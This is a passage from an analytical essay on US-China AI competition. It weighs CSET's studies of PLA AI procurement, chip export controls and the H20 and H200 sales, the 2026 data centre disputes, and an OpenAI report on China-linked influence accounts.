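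In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, of which 243 were companies that did not report any state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the universities and research institutes. But the state-owned companies' contracts were larger, averaging about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for the companies that did not report state ownership. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military radar and other electronics, won 90 contracts.

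Military-civil fusion is supposed to achieve this, though McFaul and colleagues don't claim that the policy caused it. A company that reports no state ownership may still have close ties to the state. The most successful company in this group, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech translation system and one for decision-support software. It separated from its parent company in 2021, but the parent's executives reportedly kept a stake. The parent had helped build surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet.

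### Requests for submarine detection, decision aids and deepfakes

The most recent of the three studies, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examines what the PLA says it wants. It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and concentrates on those for command, intelligence and targeting.

Many requests concerned the sea. The PLA wanted software that could recognise submarines from sonar recordings and help torpedoes home in on a target. It also wanted maps and forecasts of the ocean's background noise, salinity and temperature, which affect how well sonar works. American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and would matter greatly in a war over Taiwan, so Probasco and colleagues concluded that the PLA was trying to reduce an American advantage.

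Other requests were for decision aids, programs that collect information and suggest what a commander should do. One was supposed to predict how certain kinds of events would develop. Another would let an operator control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Many armed forces are developing such tools, but the PLA has a particular reason to want them, because its leaders doubt their own officers' judgement.

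The PLA also asked for a searchable "fake sample library" of video, sound, images and text in at least ten languages, with software to put one person's face on another's body. It separately requested portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, where the audience would presumably be Chinese citizens. Much of the rest was ordinary security equipment. One base wanted more than 1,000 cameras, and another unit wanted software to check whether a phone's owner had been gambling.

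Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by purpose, so they can't say what share concerned submarines. They also included doubtful cases. In the requests about space, the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object a sensor detects, and "algorithm" may refer to ordinary orbital calculations. A map of the seabed can serve scientists as well as submarine hunters. The researchers reasonably assumed a military or security purpose because the requests came from the PLA, but this assumption makes the list longer.

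### Why a request is not a weapon

A request shows what a military unit wants. A supplier still has to win the contract and build the system, and the military then has to test it, connect it to its sensors and weapons, and train people to use it. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues took this as a sign that the PLA was experimenting and did not expect every experiment to succeed. They had no evidence on whether any of the systems worked or whether the PLA adopted them.

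American experience is a reason for caution here, because a Chinese analyst who counted the weapons promised under Replicator in 2023 as already fielded would have overestimated the Pentagon's arsenal.

The researchers did not match the 9,000 requests to the 2,857 awards, so it would also be wrong to conclude that the PLA got about a third of what it wanted. The requests include early notices of intent as well as formal tenders, so the same purchase may appear more than once.

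The PLA's secret purchases bias the published records in the other direction. About a quarter of the records from 2020 were marked confidential or secret, and Fedasiuk and colleagues left these out when they counted AI contracts. Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons among the requests from 2023 and 2024, presumably because the PLA doesn't advertise for those. The published records therefore miss the most expensive and dangerous work, and they probably overrepresent small jobs for civilian companies, since the PLA publishes requests partly to find new suppliers. No outsider knows how much is missing, so it is a mistake to treat the missing work as zero or to assume the worst about it.

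In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, his testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Stokes (2024) said that public information on the AI systems the PLA already uses "remains sparse". As far as he could tell, none of the PLA's lethal weapons had meaningful autonomy based on AI. He also warned that Chinese secrecy could one day lead to a strategic surprise.

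At a military parade in September 2025, China displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade was good evidence that the machines existed, but it didn't show how much they can do without an operator.

### Doubts among Chinese experts

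Chinese military writers are less confident than the requests might suggest. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and closely studied the 59 that discussed obstacles. Twenty of these were by people at the PLA or its academies, and 16 by engineers and researchers in the arms industry. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. Writers at Tsinghua University said China's military use of AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thought was probably an exaggeration.

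Their complaints were often practical. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy said that some military data was still on paper. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI systems, and exercises are a poor substitute. Others complained about the quality of Chinese sensors, radio links that an enemy could jam, and the lack of common standards. Several doubted that anyone could test an autonomous weapon in enough situations to trust it, and some feared that such weapons would kill civilians or start a war by mistake.

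The experts were particularly doubtful about the underwater work because they thought China's underwater sensors weren't good enough and because it is very hard to send data over long distances through water. The PLA's later requests for better submarine detection can therefore be read partly as an admission that it didn't have a good enough system.

But Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed problems, so they were bound to sound gloomier than Chinese military writing as a whole. Many of the writers had no access to secret programmes, and those who did could not have described them. The articles are also several years old, and Chinese AI has improved a great deal since 2022. Chinese experts may have the same incentive as American ones to warn that the other side is ahead, since such warnings help them get research money.

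Lee similarly reports in *Overtaking on the Curve?* that most Chinese analysts and many foreign ones seemed to think the PLA "remains far from implementing revolutionary uses of defense AI". Takagi (2025), a Japanese colonel, raised the possibility in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* that China is betting too much on the technology. If it is, the PLA's large investment is compatible with its modest results so far.

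### Whether CSET's funding matters

CSET opened in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Yi-Ling Liu puts both organisations in the group around President Biden that worried about AGI and wanted to hold China back. Like that group, CSET's researchers argue for limits on chip sales to China. It is fair to ask of them, as of Wang, whether their evidence supports what they say.

CSET has often published findings that make China look weaker. In 2018 a senior US Air Force general said that China would spend $70 billion on AI by 2020. MIT Technology Review called the origin of that figure something of a mystery, and CSET's estimates were far lower. CSET also published Bresnick's study of Chinese doubts, which an organization trying to frighten Congress would probably not have published.

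A more serious problem is that outsiders can't check all the studies equally well. CSET put the contract data from 2020 online, so anyone who disagrees with the count of 343 can redo it. Probasco and colleagues did not cite the individual requests they quoted, because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, but they invite readers with questions to contact them. For now, readers have to trust their selection and translations, and this study required the most judgement about what to include.

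The funding probably matters more for the recommendations than for the numbers. In a *Foreign Affairs* article summarised by The Decoder, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul urged the Pentagon to work more closely with the leading AI companies and bring in their engineers, which would mean more business for those companies. The advice may still be good, but it doesn't follow from a list of what the PLA wants to buy.

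### What the critics write about the PLA

The CSET researchers supply evidence for the counter-critique but do not themselves accuse the critics of ignoring what the Chinese military buys. In their 2026 study, Probasco and colleagues do not challenge the AI Now Institute or the Quincy Institute. They come closest when they write that "Beijing is backing up its words with concrete steps in technology acquisition", which answers anyone who thinks China is only talking. Bresnick, by contrast, objects to Americans who assume that Chinese experts have no qualms about military AI. Judging whether the accusation is fair requires comparing CSET's findings with what the critics wrote.

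Of the critics, Roberto González comes closest to denying the threat. He attributes the Pentagon's spending on technology partly to overestimates of China's abilities. The Chinese experts Bresnick discusses would agree that some Americans overestimate China's military, but that military can still be improving. CSET's findings are evidence against the stronger claim that American concern rests only on exaggeration.

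The AI Now Institute mostly left Chinese military purchases aside in 2023. It said that arguments against antitrust based on the race were "being cynically promoted by industry interests". That was a claim about lobbyists, and the institute could make it without discussing purchases such as sonar, which have no bearing on how Amazon treats its merchants. The omission matters more when the institute warns that talk of a race weakens the testing of military AI, because people need to know how fast the PLA is moving to decide how much testing, if any, to give up for speed.

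James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, objects to the term "arms race" for a more debatable reason. He argues that AI is a software tool, "not easily made lethal", and that the competition is mainly between businesses. But the PLA has asked for AI that improves the aim of torpedoes and helps missiles distinguish a target from its background, so some of this software is close to lethal use. Responsible Statecraft also rightly stresses that most advances in AI come from companies rather than governments, but this is less reassuring in China's case because hundreds of those companies work for the military.

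Several critics accept that the competition is real, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh did in 2018. He now calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction," but he is not referring to the PLA's purchases. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, a critic of Washington's strategy, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that "the competition with China is real and the risks are genuine." He is mainly attacking the belief in a race to AGI. Even Arbel and Tokson, in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, expect military competition to continue after each breakthrough.

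None of these critics denies that China's military is seriously interested in AI. The counter-critique is right that some of them pay little attention to that interest, but it goes too far in treating this as denial, especially when the critic was writing about domestic laws.

### From finding submarines to leaving AI companies alone

The PLA's purchases would weaken the critics' case much more if they showed that the industry was right about regulation. Suppose a lobbyist tells Congress not to regulate AI companies because the PLA is buying AI to find American submarines. The claim about the PLA is true, at least in the sense that it has asked for such systems and bought some of the equipment. But the conclusion needs several more premises, and the lobbyist has to supply evidence for each.

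The systems would have to work well enough to endanger American submarines. They may one day, but no public evidence shows that they do now, and Chinese experts have described serious technical problems.

The American response would then have to depend on better AI. Some of it might, since AI can help plan a submarine's route or find enemy sensors. Probasco and colleagues recommend ways to deceive Chinese sensors and to keep operating when those sensors detect something. Doing so could also involve decoys, quieter submarines and different tactics, which don't come from AI companies.

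That AI would also have to come from the companies and products that Congress wants to regulate. A program that recognises submarines learns from sonar recordings, and a defence contractor could build it without the newest chatbot. The bills in Congress dealt with search results, app stores and customers' data. State safety laws such as California's SB 53 have a closer connection, because they apply to the most capable models. But Probasco and colleagues warn that America's lead in such models does not guarantee that its military will use AI better than the PLA. If they are right, protecting that lead from regulation would help the Navy less than the lobbyist assumes.

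The rule would have to delay the Navy's work enough to matter. Scott Alexander's figures imply that a law that mainly requires safety plans and tests would cause a delay of three to six days, while a navy takes years to equip a fleet of submarines.

Finally, the military loss would have to outweigh the benefit of the rule, and Congress would have to lack a simpler way to avoid that loss. For example, Congress could exempt work for the armed forces, much as the sponsors of the antitrust bill added protections against foreign adversaries.

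A different rule might meet all these conditions. If a law made the Navy wait six months for a model it needed to protect its submarines, the PLA's purchases would be a good reason to change that law. But the lobbyist would have to identify the law and show the delay. Lewis complains that people usually "start with the technology and leap to the conclusion of increased power", and the lobbyist makes a second leap, from Chinese power to American deregulation.

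### From profit to an invented threat

Palantir, Scale AI and their investors make money when Americans fear the PLA, but it would be the opposite mistake to conclude that the companies invented the danger.

That doesn't follow, because belief in the danger doesn't depend on what the companies say. Chinese officers wrote the requests in Chinese for Chinese suppliers, who had no reason to help Palantir sell software in Washington. The PLA's interest also predates most of the American lobbying. China's 2015 defence white paper mentioned the intelligentization of warfare two years before the State Council published its national AI plan.

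It is much more likely that the PLA published these requests to find suppliers than that China faked them to impress or mislead foreigners. Thousands of small orders for cameras, alarms and warehouse software would be a strange choice for that purpose, and the later requests have since disappeared from public view.

Profit is also poor evidence of whether the PLA is becoming more dangerous. American arms companies will sell more if it is, or if Congress mistakenly believes it is.

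A company's profit motive is a good reason to check its figures, and Wang's did not hold up. But people with nothing to sell can exaggerate too, as with the mysterious $70 billion figure, which came from a general. A much lower figure came from researchers at CSET, which Liu counts among the promoters of the race.

### What the purchases do justify

CSET's findings are most clearly useful for defence planning. If the PLA is developing better ways to find submarines and track satellites, the Pentagon has reason to invest in hiding, protecting or replacing its own. It can do this before it knows which Chinese systems work, because building a submarine takes much longer than writing a sonar program. The findings are much less useful for deciding how much to spend in total. For example, they can't show whether $54.6 billion is the right amount for American drones.

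Washington and Beijing have reason to discuss the decision aids. A program that uses foreign news to predict a crisis could mistake an exercise for an attack or be misled by planted false reports. A commander who distrusts his own officers may trust its output too readily. Probasco and colleagues doubt that the two governments would sign a binding agreement, but they think talks could lead to minimum technical standards. They take the PLA's plans seriously, and their advice requires cooperation with China.

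The findings also support closer screening of the PLA's suppliers. Only 8 per cent of the 273 suppliers in the 2021 study were on American export control and sanctions lists. Four years later, McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of both the research institutions and the companies without reported state ownership were still not under American sanctions. An American university could be sharing research with a laboratory that also works on drone swarms, or a fund could be investing in a company that translates intercepted speech for the PLA.

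Screening has drawbacks too. McFaul and colleagues warn that a general ban on working with Chinese universities would also end useful research and could isolate American scientists. A fixed list would be hard to keep up to date, since more than 1,200 of the 1,560 winners in 2023 and 2024 had won only one contract. Checking each partner's record of military contracts before a project starts would make more sense, but that depends on the PLA continuing to publish them.

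## Export controls on AI chips

The PLA's purchases are more relevant to export controls than to antitrust or state safety laws, because a chip sold to a Chinese company can end up in a military computer. Export controls also divide technology companies more than the other policies in this debate. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, has lost billions of dollars to controls that other American companies supported. The controls are therefore a good test of whether the race narrative serves the whole industry or only parts of it.

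### How the October 2022 controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, announced the controls on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) summarises the rules, which required companies to have a licence to send China advanced AI chips or computers containing them. The requirement also covered many chips made outside the United States, which was essential because a Taiwanese company manufactures Nvidia's chips.

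Other restrictions were meant to stop China from making such chips itself. American suppliers needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that made processors at 16 nanometres or below, and BIS would normally refuse the licence if the factory was Chinese-owned. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories develop or produce chips.

The export limit was based on chips' performance, so Nvidia could design chips that stayed within it. For China, it made the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower connections to other chips. Nvidia sold the A800 there legally until the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the limit in October 2023. It then designed the H20 to fit the new limit.

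### The officials and researchers behind the controls

BIS gave mainly military reasons for the controls. It said that China used advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and improve autonomous systems, and to monitor its own citizens. In the rule itself, BIS (2022) cited military-civil fusion. If civilian companies work for the armed forces, a ban on selling only to the armed forces is easy to evade.

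Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (2022), had told a conference of Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (quoted by CSIS). This aim goes well beyond keeping chips out of weapons. The Cairo Review links the controls to a wish to slow China's progress towards AGI.

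Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces much of the work on the controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, among them Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. They were officials and researchers who did not work in the chip business. Chhabra joined Anthropic years later, as did the founder of Open Philanthropy, CSET's original funder, but those moves are weak evidence of motives in 2022. The industry did have some input, since Schmidt's national security commission, which included several technology executives, had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021.

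Researchers disagreed about how strict export controls should be. In an earlier brief on the Chinese military's orders for American-designed chips, CSET warned that an embargo could damage American security and economic interests. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* set out the most common criticism in 2022, that Nvidia's Chinese revenue would go to Chinese chip designers, giving them enough customers to catch up. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* answered that Beijing had already decided in 2015 to replace American chips. It also cited a Wall Street Journal review of procurement records, which found that China's main nuclear weapons institute had repeatedly bought American chips. The two arguments about China's chip industry can both be true, because Beijing wanted its own chips before 2022 but Chinese AI companies had little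 reason to buy them while they could get Nvidia's.

### The same race, opposite conclusions

In September 2025 the two sides met at a conference in Washington, which Axios covered in *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that chips might be the only advantage America had left, and that selling them to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, wanted to measure success by market share. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the government should control the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity to spread American technology around the world. Axios concluded that people could use the race to support almost any position.

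Amodei's argument depends on the race to AGI. In a 2024 essay he proposed that a group of allied countries build powerful AI quickly while denying their rivals the chips to do the same. The allies could then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in exchange for political reform. If AGI is near, every chip that China doesn't get helps preserve the lead this plan requires.

Nvidia and David Sacks argue against stronger controls on the grounds that the US is competing with China for markets. Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips write their software for those chips, which makes it expensive to switch to Huawei, China's leading chip designer. Sacks would therefore rather have Chinese AI systems run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also opposed stronger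 controls. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

The available figures offer some support to both sides. Epoch AI research cited by Billman in The Wire China found that over 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. This suggests that cutting off the supply would hurt Chinese developers, but also that their reliance on Nvidia was worth preserving. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a former Trump administration official who supports the controls, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. If he is right, Huawei's protected market hasn't yet enabled it to make chips that can compete with Nvidia's.

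Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) presents DeepSeek as a dilemma for the controls. Either DeepSeek built its R1 model without American chips, which makes the controls pointless, or it obtained restricted ones, which means the controls don't work. But controls can slow a country down without stopping it. DeepSeek trained on American-designed chips, and BIS allowed China to buy some of the relevant kinds until 2023.

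### What each company gains or loses

Nvidia has lost the most. When the administration stopped sales of its H20 chip to China in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. AMD, which also made a chip for China, expected charges of up to $800 million.

Anthropic buys computing power rather than selling chips. Export limits slow its Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers, so chief executive Dario Amodei's support for them suits his business. But Anthropic says it has also given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party. And Amodei went on criticising chip sales to China after Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. He would probably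 have kept quiet if he cared only about the next year's results.

The large cloud companies have reason to oppose complicated export rules because they operate data centres in many countries, but they also compete with Chinese buyers for scarce chips. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon and Microsoft supported a bill to make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia fought the bill, and Congress left it out of that year's defence act. The trade council's opposition to stronger controls therefore doesn't show that all its members agree with Nvidia.

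OpenAI has proposed strict controls on chip exports to China and easier exports elsewhere, which would hold back its Chinese competitors without hindering its own data centres abroad.

### Permission to sell the H20 and the H200

None of the major companies that sent in suggestions for the AI Action Plan in March 2025 proposed giving China access to leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World. After the H20 ban the following month, Huang personally lobbied Trump, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed the ban after three months. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from the renewed sales.

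Security experts and officials from Trump's first administration called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter. Others suspected that Trump wanted something from Beijing in trade talks. That is plausible, and makes it hard to say how much of the decision was due to Huang.

Nvidia gained little from the reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick bluntly repeated the industry's argument on television, saying the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Phenomenal World reports that this angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20, and that China's internet regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether.

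In December 2025 Trump went much further and allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The government would now take 25 per cent of the revenue (Babic and Wong, 2026). The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect its share as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). This was probably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

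The payment is hard to justify on security grounds. If the H200 would help the PLA, giving the US government a quarter of the price doesn't make the chip less useful, and the money gives the government a reason to approve more sales. The conditions in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) make more sense. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications for such chips case by case instead of normally refusing them. Sellers must show that exports won't delay American orders, and they can ship China at most half as many of a given chip as they ship to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips first, and Chinese buyers must screen the people who use them.

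Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that chip sales to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which was essentially Nvidia's argument. Tang and Tran (2026), of the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, disagreed in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. They concluded that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term without achieving the policy's stated purpose.

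By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. The figures come from a House committee report covered in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, but Nvidia describes the process as slow and strict.

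Although the US had approved exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Months earlier, Sacks had said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chips. Beijing's refusal is a problem for Sacks's strategy, which only works if China is willing to become dependent.

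### The reversal of November 2026

Sales eventually picked up. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports $2.4 billion in licensed sales of the H200's product family to China in the third quarter. But on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping those chips to China and expected no more such sales.

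American officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports to the company.

On 15 November, two days before Kress's statement, the administration released a rule to close a gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence if they know a data centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. About 760 H200s would reach the limit. Sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also require a licence, unless the customer is American. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council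 had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau.

The new rule could cost Nvidia far more than the end of direct sales, which costs it $2.4 billion a quarter, or less than $10 billion a year. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rule will reduce the company's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress said that demand for newer chips would make up for the loss. If so, the controls cost Nvidia less than the lost sales suggest, but its argument that it needs Chinese revenue to stay ahead is also weaker.

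Huang's lobbying helped win permission to sell two chips, one of them much better than anything China could legally buy before. It did not get Beijing to accept them or prevent the rule against renting chips abroad. Bessent said on 20 November that older chips needed no further restrictions, so the permission was still in place after Nvidia had stopped using it.

### What the PLA does with American computing power

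CSET made a new case for the controls in April 2026, two days before a House committee was due to discuss bills to tighten them. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick used PLA procurement documents to argue that American computing power reaches the Chinese military in two ways.

Export controls could also affect the PLA in a less obvious way, through Chinese AI models. The PLA has requested systems based on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, and Chinese developers trained many such models on American-designed chips. In August 2025 one unit wanted DeepSeek for translation and for analysing flight paths. The PLA also requested a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training system that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". McFaul and Bresnick reason that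 if limits on chips slow DeepSeek down, they will eventually slow the PLA too.

The PLA also asks for the chips themselves. In May 2025 one of its laboratories requested sixteen export-controlled Nvidia H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. In another document, the PLA requested 10 million hours of supercomputer time from a supplier with restricted Nvidia chips. Huang went too far when he said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns. The PLA requires Chinese technology in many of the documents, but it asks for American hardware in hundreds of others.

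McFaul and Bresnick admit that they can't measure how many American chips the PLA uses. In response to similar findings, an Nvidia spokesman quoted by Tom's Hardware said that an advanced AI system usually needs at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the documents show. That is a fair point about training a leading model, but a weak one about simulating a missile, which may take only a few dozen chips. WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese business records, found Nvidia's A100 in 177 military procurement records despite the 2022 ban. It also found failed tenders and shortages, so the controls caused the PLA some trouble.

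Such small orders are a weak reason to tighten the controls further, because a laboratory that needs sixteen chips can probably buy them from a smuggler, whatever Washington decides about Alibaba. The argument about models is stronger because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips. Even so, CNAS estimates that smugglers brought 140,000 American chips into China in 2024. The PLA can also keep using the DeepSeek models it already has, and an older model is good enough for translation. New models matter much more for hacking, where the best ones have improved quickly.

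The documents therefore support the conclusion that more American chips would help the PLA, though by an unknown amount. McFaul and Bresnick go further, writing that the harm to national security from inaction would far outweigh the cost of stronger controls to industry. They had deliberately set aside the economic trade-offs and China's efforts to make its own chips, the two issues on which Nvidia bases its case.

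American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (2025) treats any sale of advanced AI chips to China as support for its military. The conservative think tank does not sell chips either, but its position ignores differences in risk. A chip in a hospital's computer is less dangerous than one in a weapons laboratory, though it is sometimes hard to tell where a chip will end up.

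### Do the controls refute the charge?

Two administrations cited competition with China to justify export controls that cost the company that has profited most from the AI boom billions of dollars in sales. This is hard to reconcile with *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute's annual report, which describes the race as a label for policies designed to boost the technology industry (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). The institute concedes that the race is "a double-edged sword" for some firms. A defender of the narrative could argue that the controls settle the question of whether it serves the industry, because officials believed in the danger and acted on it against the industry's wishes.

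That is mostly right about October 2022, and it rules out the crudest version of the charge, that officials simply repeat what companies tell them. It is less convincing as a defence of the whole industry. Nvidia can lose money on chip controls and still gain from a ban on state AI laws. *Artificial Power* also lists the main companies in the AI market as Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving out Nvidia. Most of these companies buy far more AI chips than they sell, so controls on China do them little harm and handicap some of their competitors.

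The evidence better fits the view that each company adapts the narrative to its own business. Nvidia and AMD define winning as selling chips, while Anthropic defines it as having the best models. But if supporting the controls and opposing them both count as self-interest, nothing a company does could be evidence against this explanation.

Companies that argue against their own interests offer one test of this explanation. Su's support for controls on AMD's most advanced chips is a small example, though she had little chance of getting those controls lifted. Anthropic, which gave up revenue, is a better example, unless it expects to gain more from weaker Chinese competitors than it lost. Sullivan and Feith don't fit the explanation at all, since neither was defending a company's sales.

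Huang and Amodei could also both be right about the effects of selling chips. Sales could both keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's technology and shorten America's lead in AI. The government would then have to decide which matters more, and both companies have a stake in that decision.

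## The data centre dispute of 2026 and the accusation that critics help Beijing

Export controls may leave more AI chips for American buyers, but companies still have to build data centres to house them. By 2026 many Americans did not want one nearby. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) lists their complaints as higher electricity bills, heavy water use and noise from cooling systems. The Climate and Community Institute counts 48 projects worth $156 billion that local opposition helped to block or stall in 2025. That sum is almost half of what the five large American companies invested in AI and data centres that year, though a stalled project may still go ahead and its cost would be spread over several years.

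### "Beating China" as a reason to build

Food & Water Watch's *The Real "AI Race" Isn't With China* (2026) calls the race "a convenient lie" for the technology industry. The group campaigns for a national pause on new data centres. It argues that officials can avoid debate and regulation if they can dismiss every environmental review and every question about water or electricity prices as "helping China".

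Some officials have come close to accusing critics of data centres of helping Beijing. Fortune (2026) quotes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum as saying that places trying to build data centres were "getting bombarded with foreign-directed propaganda", which he called an attack on American competitiveness. In August, Trump said that communities rejecting data centres wanted to end up "backwards and poor", and that China "could not be happier" with the backlash (Tom's Hardware, *Trump says communities that reject data centers 'want to end up being backwards and poor'*). In these remarks, neither man addressed whether a new data centre would raise residents' electricity bills.

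There is less evidence that the argument worked. The federal government had already eased environmental review for data centres, but New York enacted a one-year pause on new ones. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports that officials in both parties increasingly backed local moratoriums. Food & Water Watch, which opposes the projects, says that more than $130 billion worth had failed in 2026 by July. If talk of China regularly overrode local objections, fewer projects would have failed.

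The China argument is also much weaker against a county than against Congress, because a developer that one county turns away can often build in another. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 would pause data centre construction nationwide, which would slow American companies while Chinese ones kept building.

### How much computing power China needs

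Food & Water Watch says the United States doesn't need enormous data centres to compete with China, because American companies are pursuing AGI through language models while Chinese developers concentrate on robots and other products with AI inside. The group says the Chinese approach "does not require the same amount of computational power". It mentions American proposals for data centres of up to 5 gigawatts, enough to power about 3.75 million homes, but gives no figure for China and no source for the comparison.

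China has much less computing power for AI, but that doesn't show that it needs less. Chinese companies sought millions of American chips and rented others abroad, which they would have had little reason to do if their plans needed so little computing.

Robots don't remove the need for data centres either. A robot may run a small model on board, but somebody has to train that model first, and spreading AI through an economy means running models for many users.

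A better version of the argument would start from the fact that Chinese developers get within months of the best American models with far fewer chips. This suggests that American companies could manage with less computing power than they say they need. But followers learn from the leader, so matching a model may take much less computing power than inventing it. Food & Water Watch goes too far when it says that the latest Chinese model outperforms the leading American ones. It has good evidence that Beijing's priorities differ from Silicon Valley's, but very little for its claims about computing.

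### What OpenAI found

On 10 June 2026 OpenAI published evidence that people in China were trying to influence this dispute. Its report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably from China, that the company had banned. The report doesn't give the number of accounts in either group.

OpenAI named the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators prompted in Chinese for short comments and images to post as if they were ordinary Americans. Their message was that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. They once requested comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, which pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The operators took their material from a genuine regional newspaper and posted the results on X with links to real news stories. OpenAI thinks they worked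 for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. They also tried to harass Chinese dissidents and wrote plans for creating believable Facebook accounts.

The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", mostly criticised American tariffs and attempts to dominate technology. Its users wanted cartoons that showed Trump but never Xi Jinping. Their vocabulary suggested a connection with China's public security system, though OpenAI couldn't establish who employed them. OpenAI also linked this group to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

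Neither campaign seems to have reached many people. OpenAI gives no audience figure, but says that most of the posts it identified got little or no visible engagement. It put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. That category covers activity on one platform with no sign of wider circulation, but OpenAI says elsewhere that the first group posted on several, so the rating may slightly understate its spread. Ben Nimmo, who leads the company's threat investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

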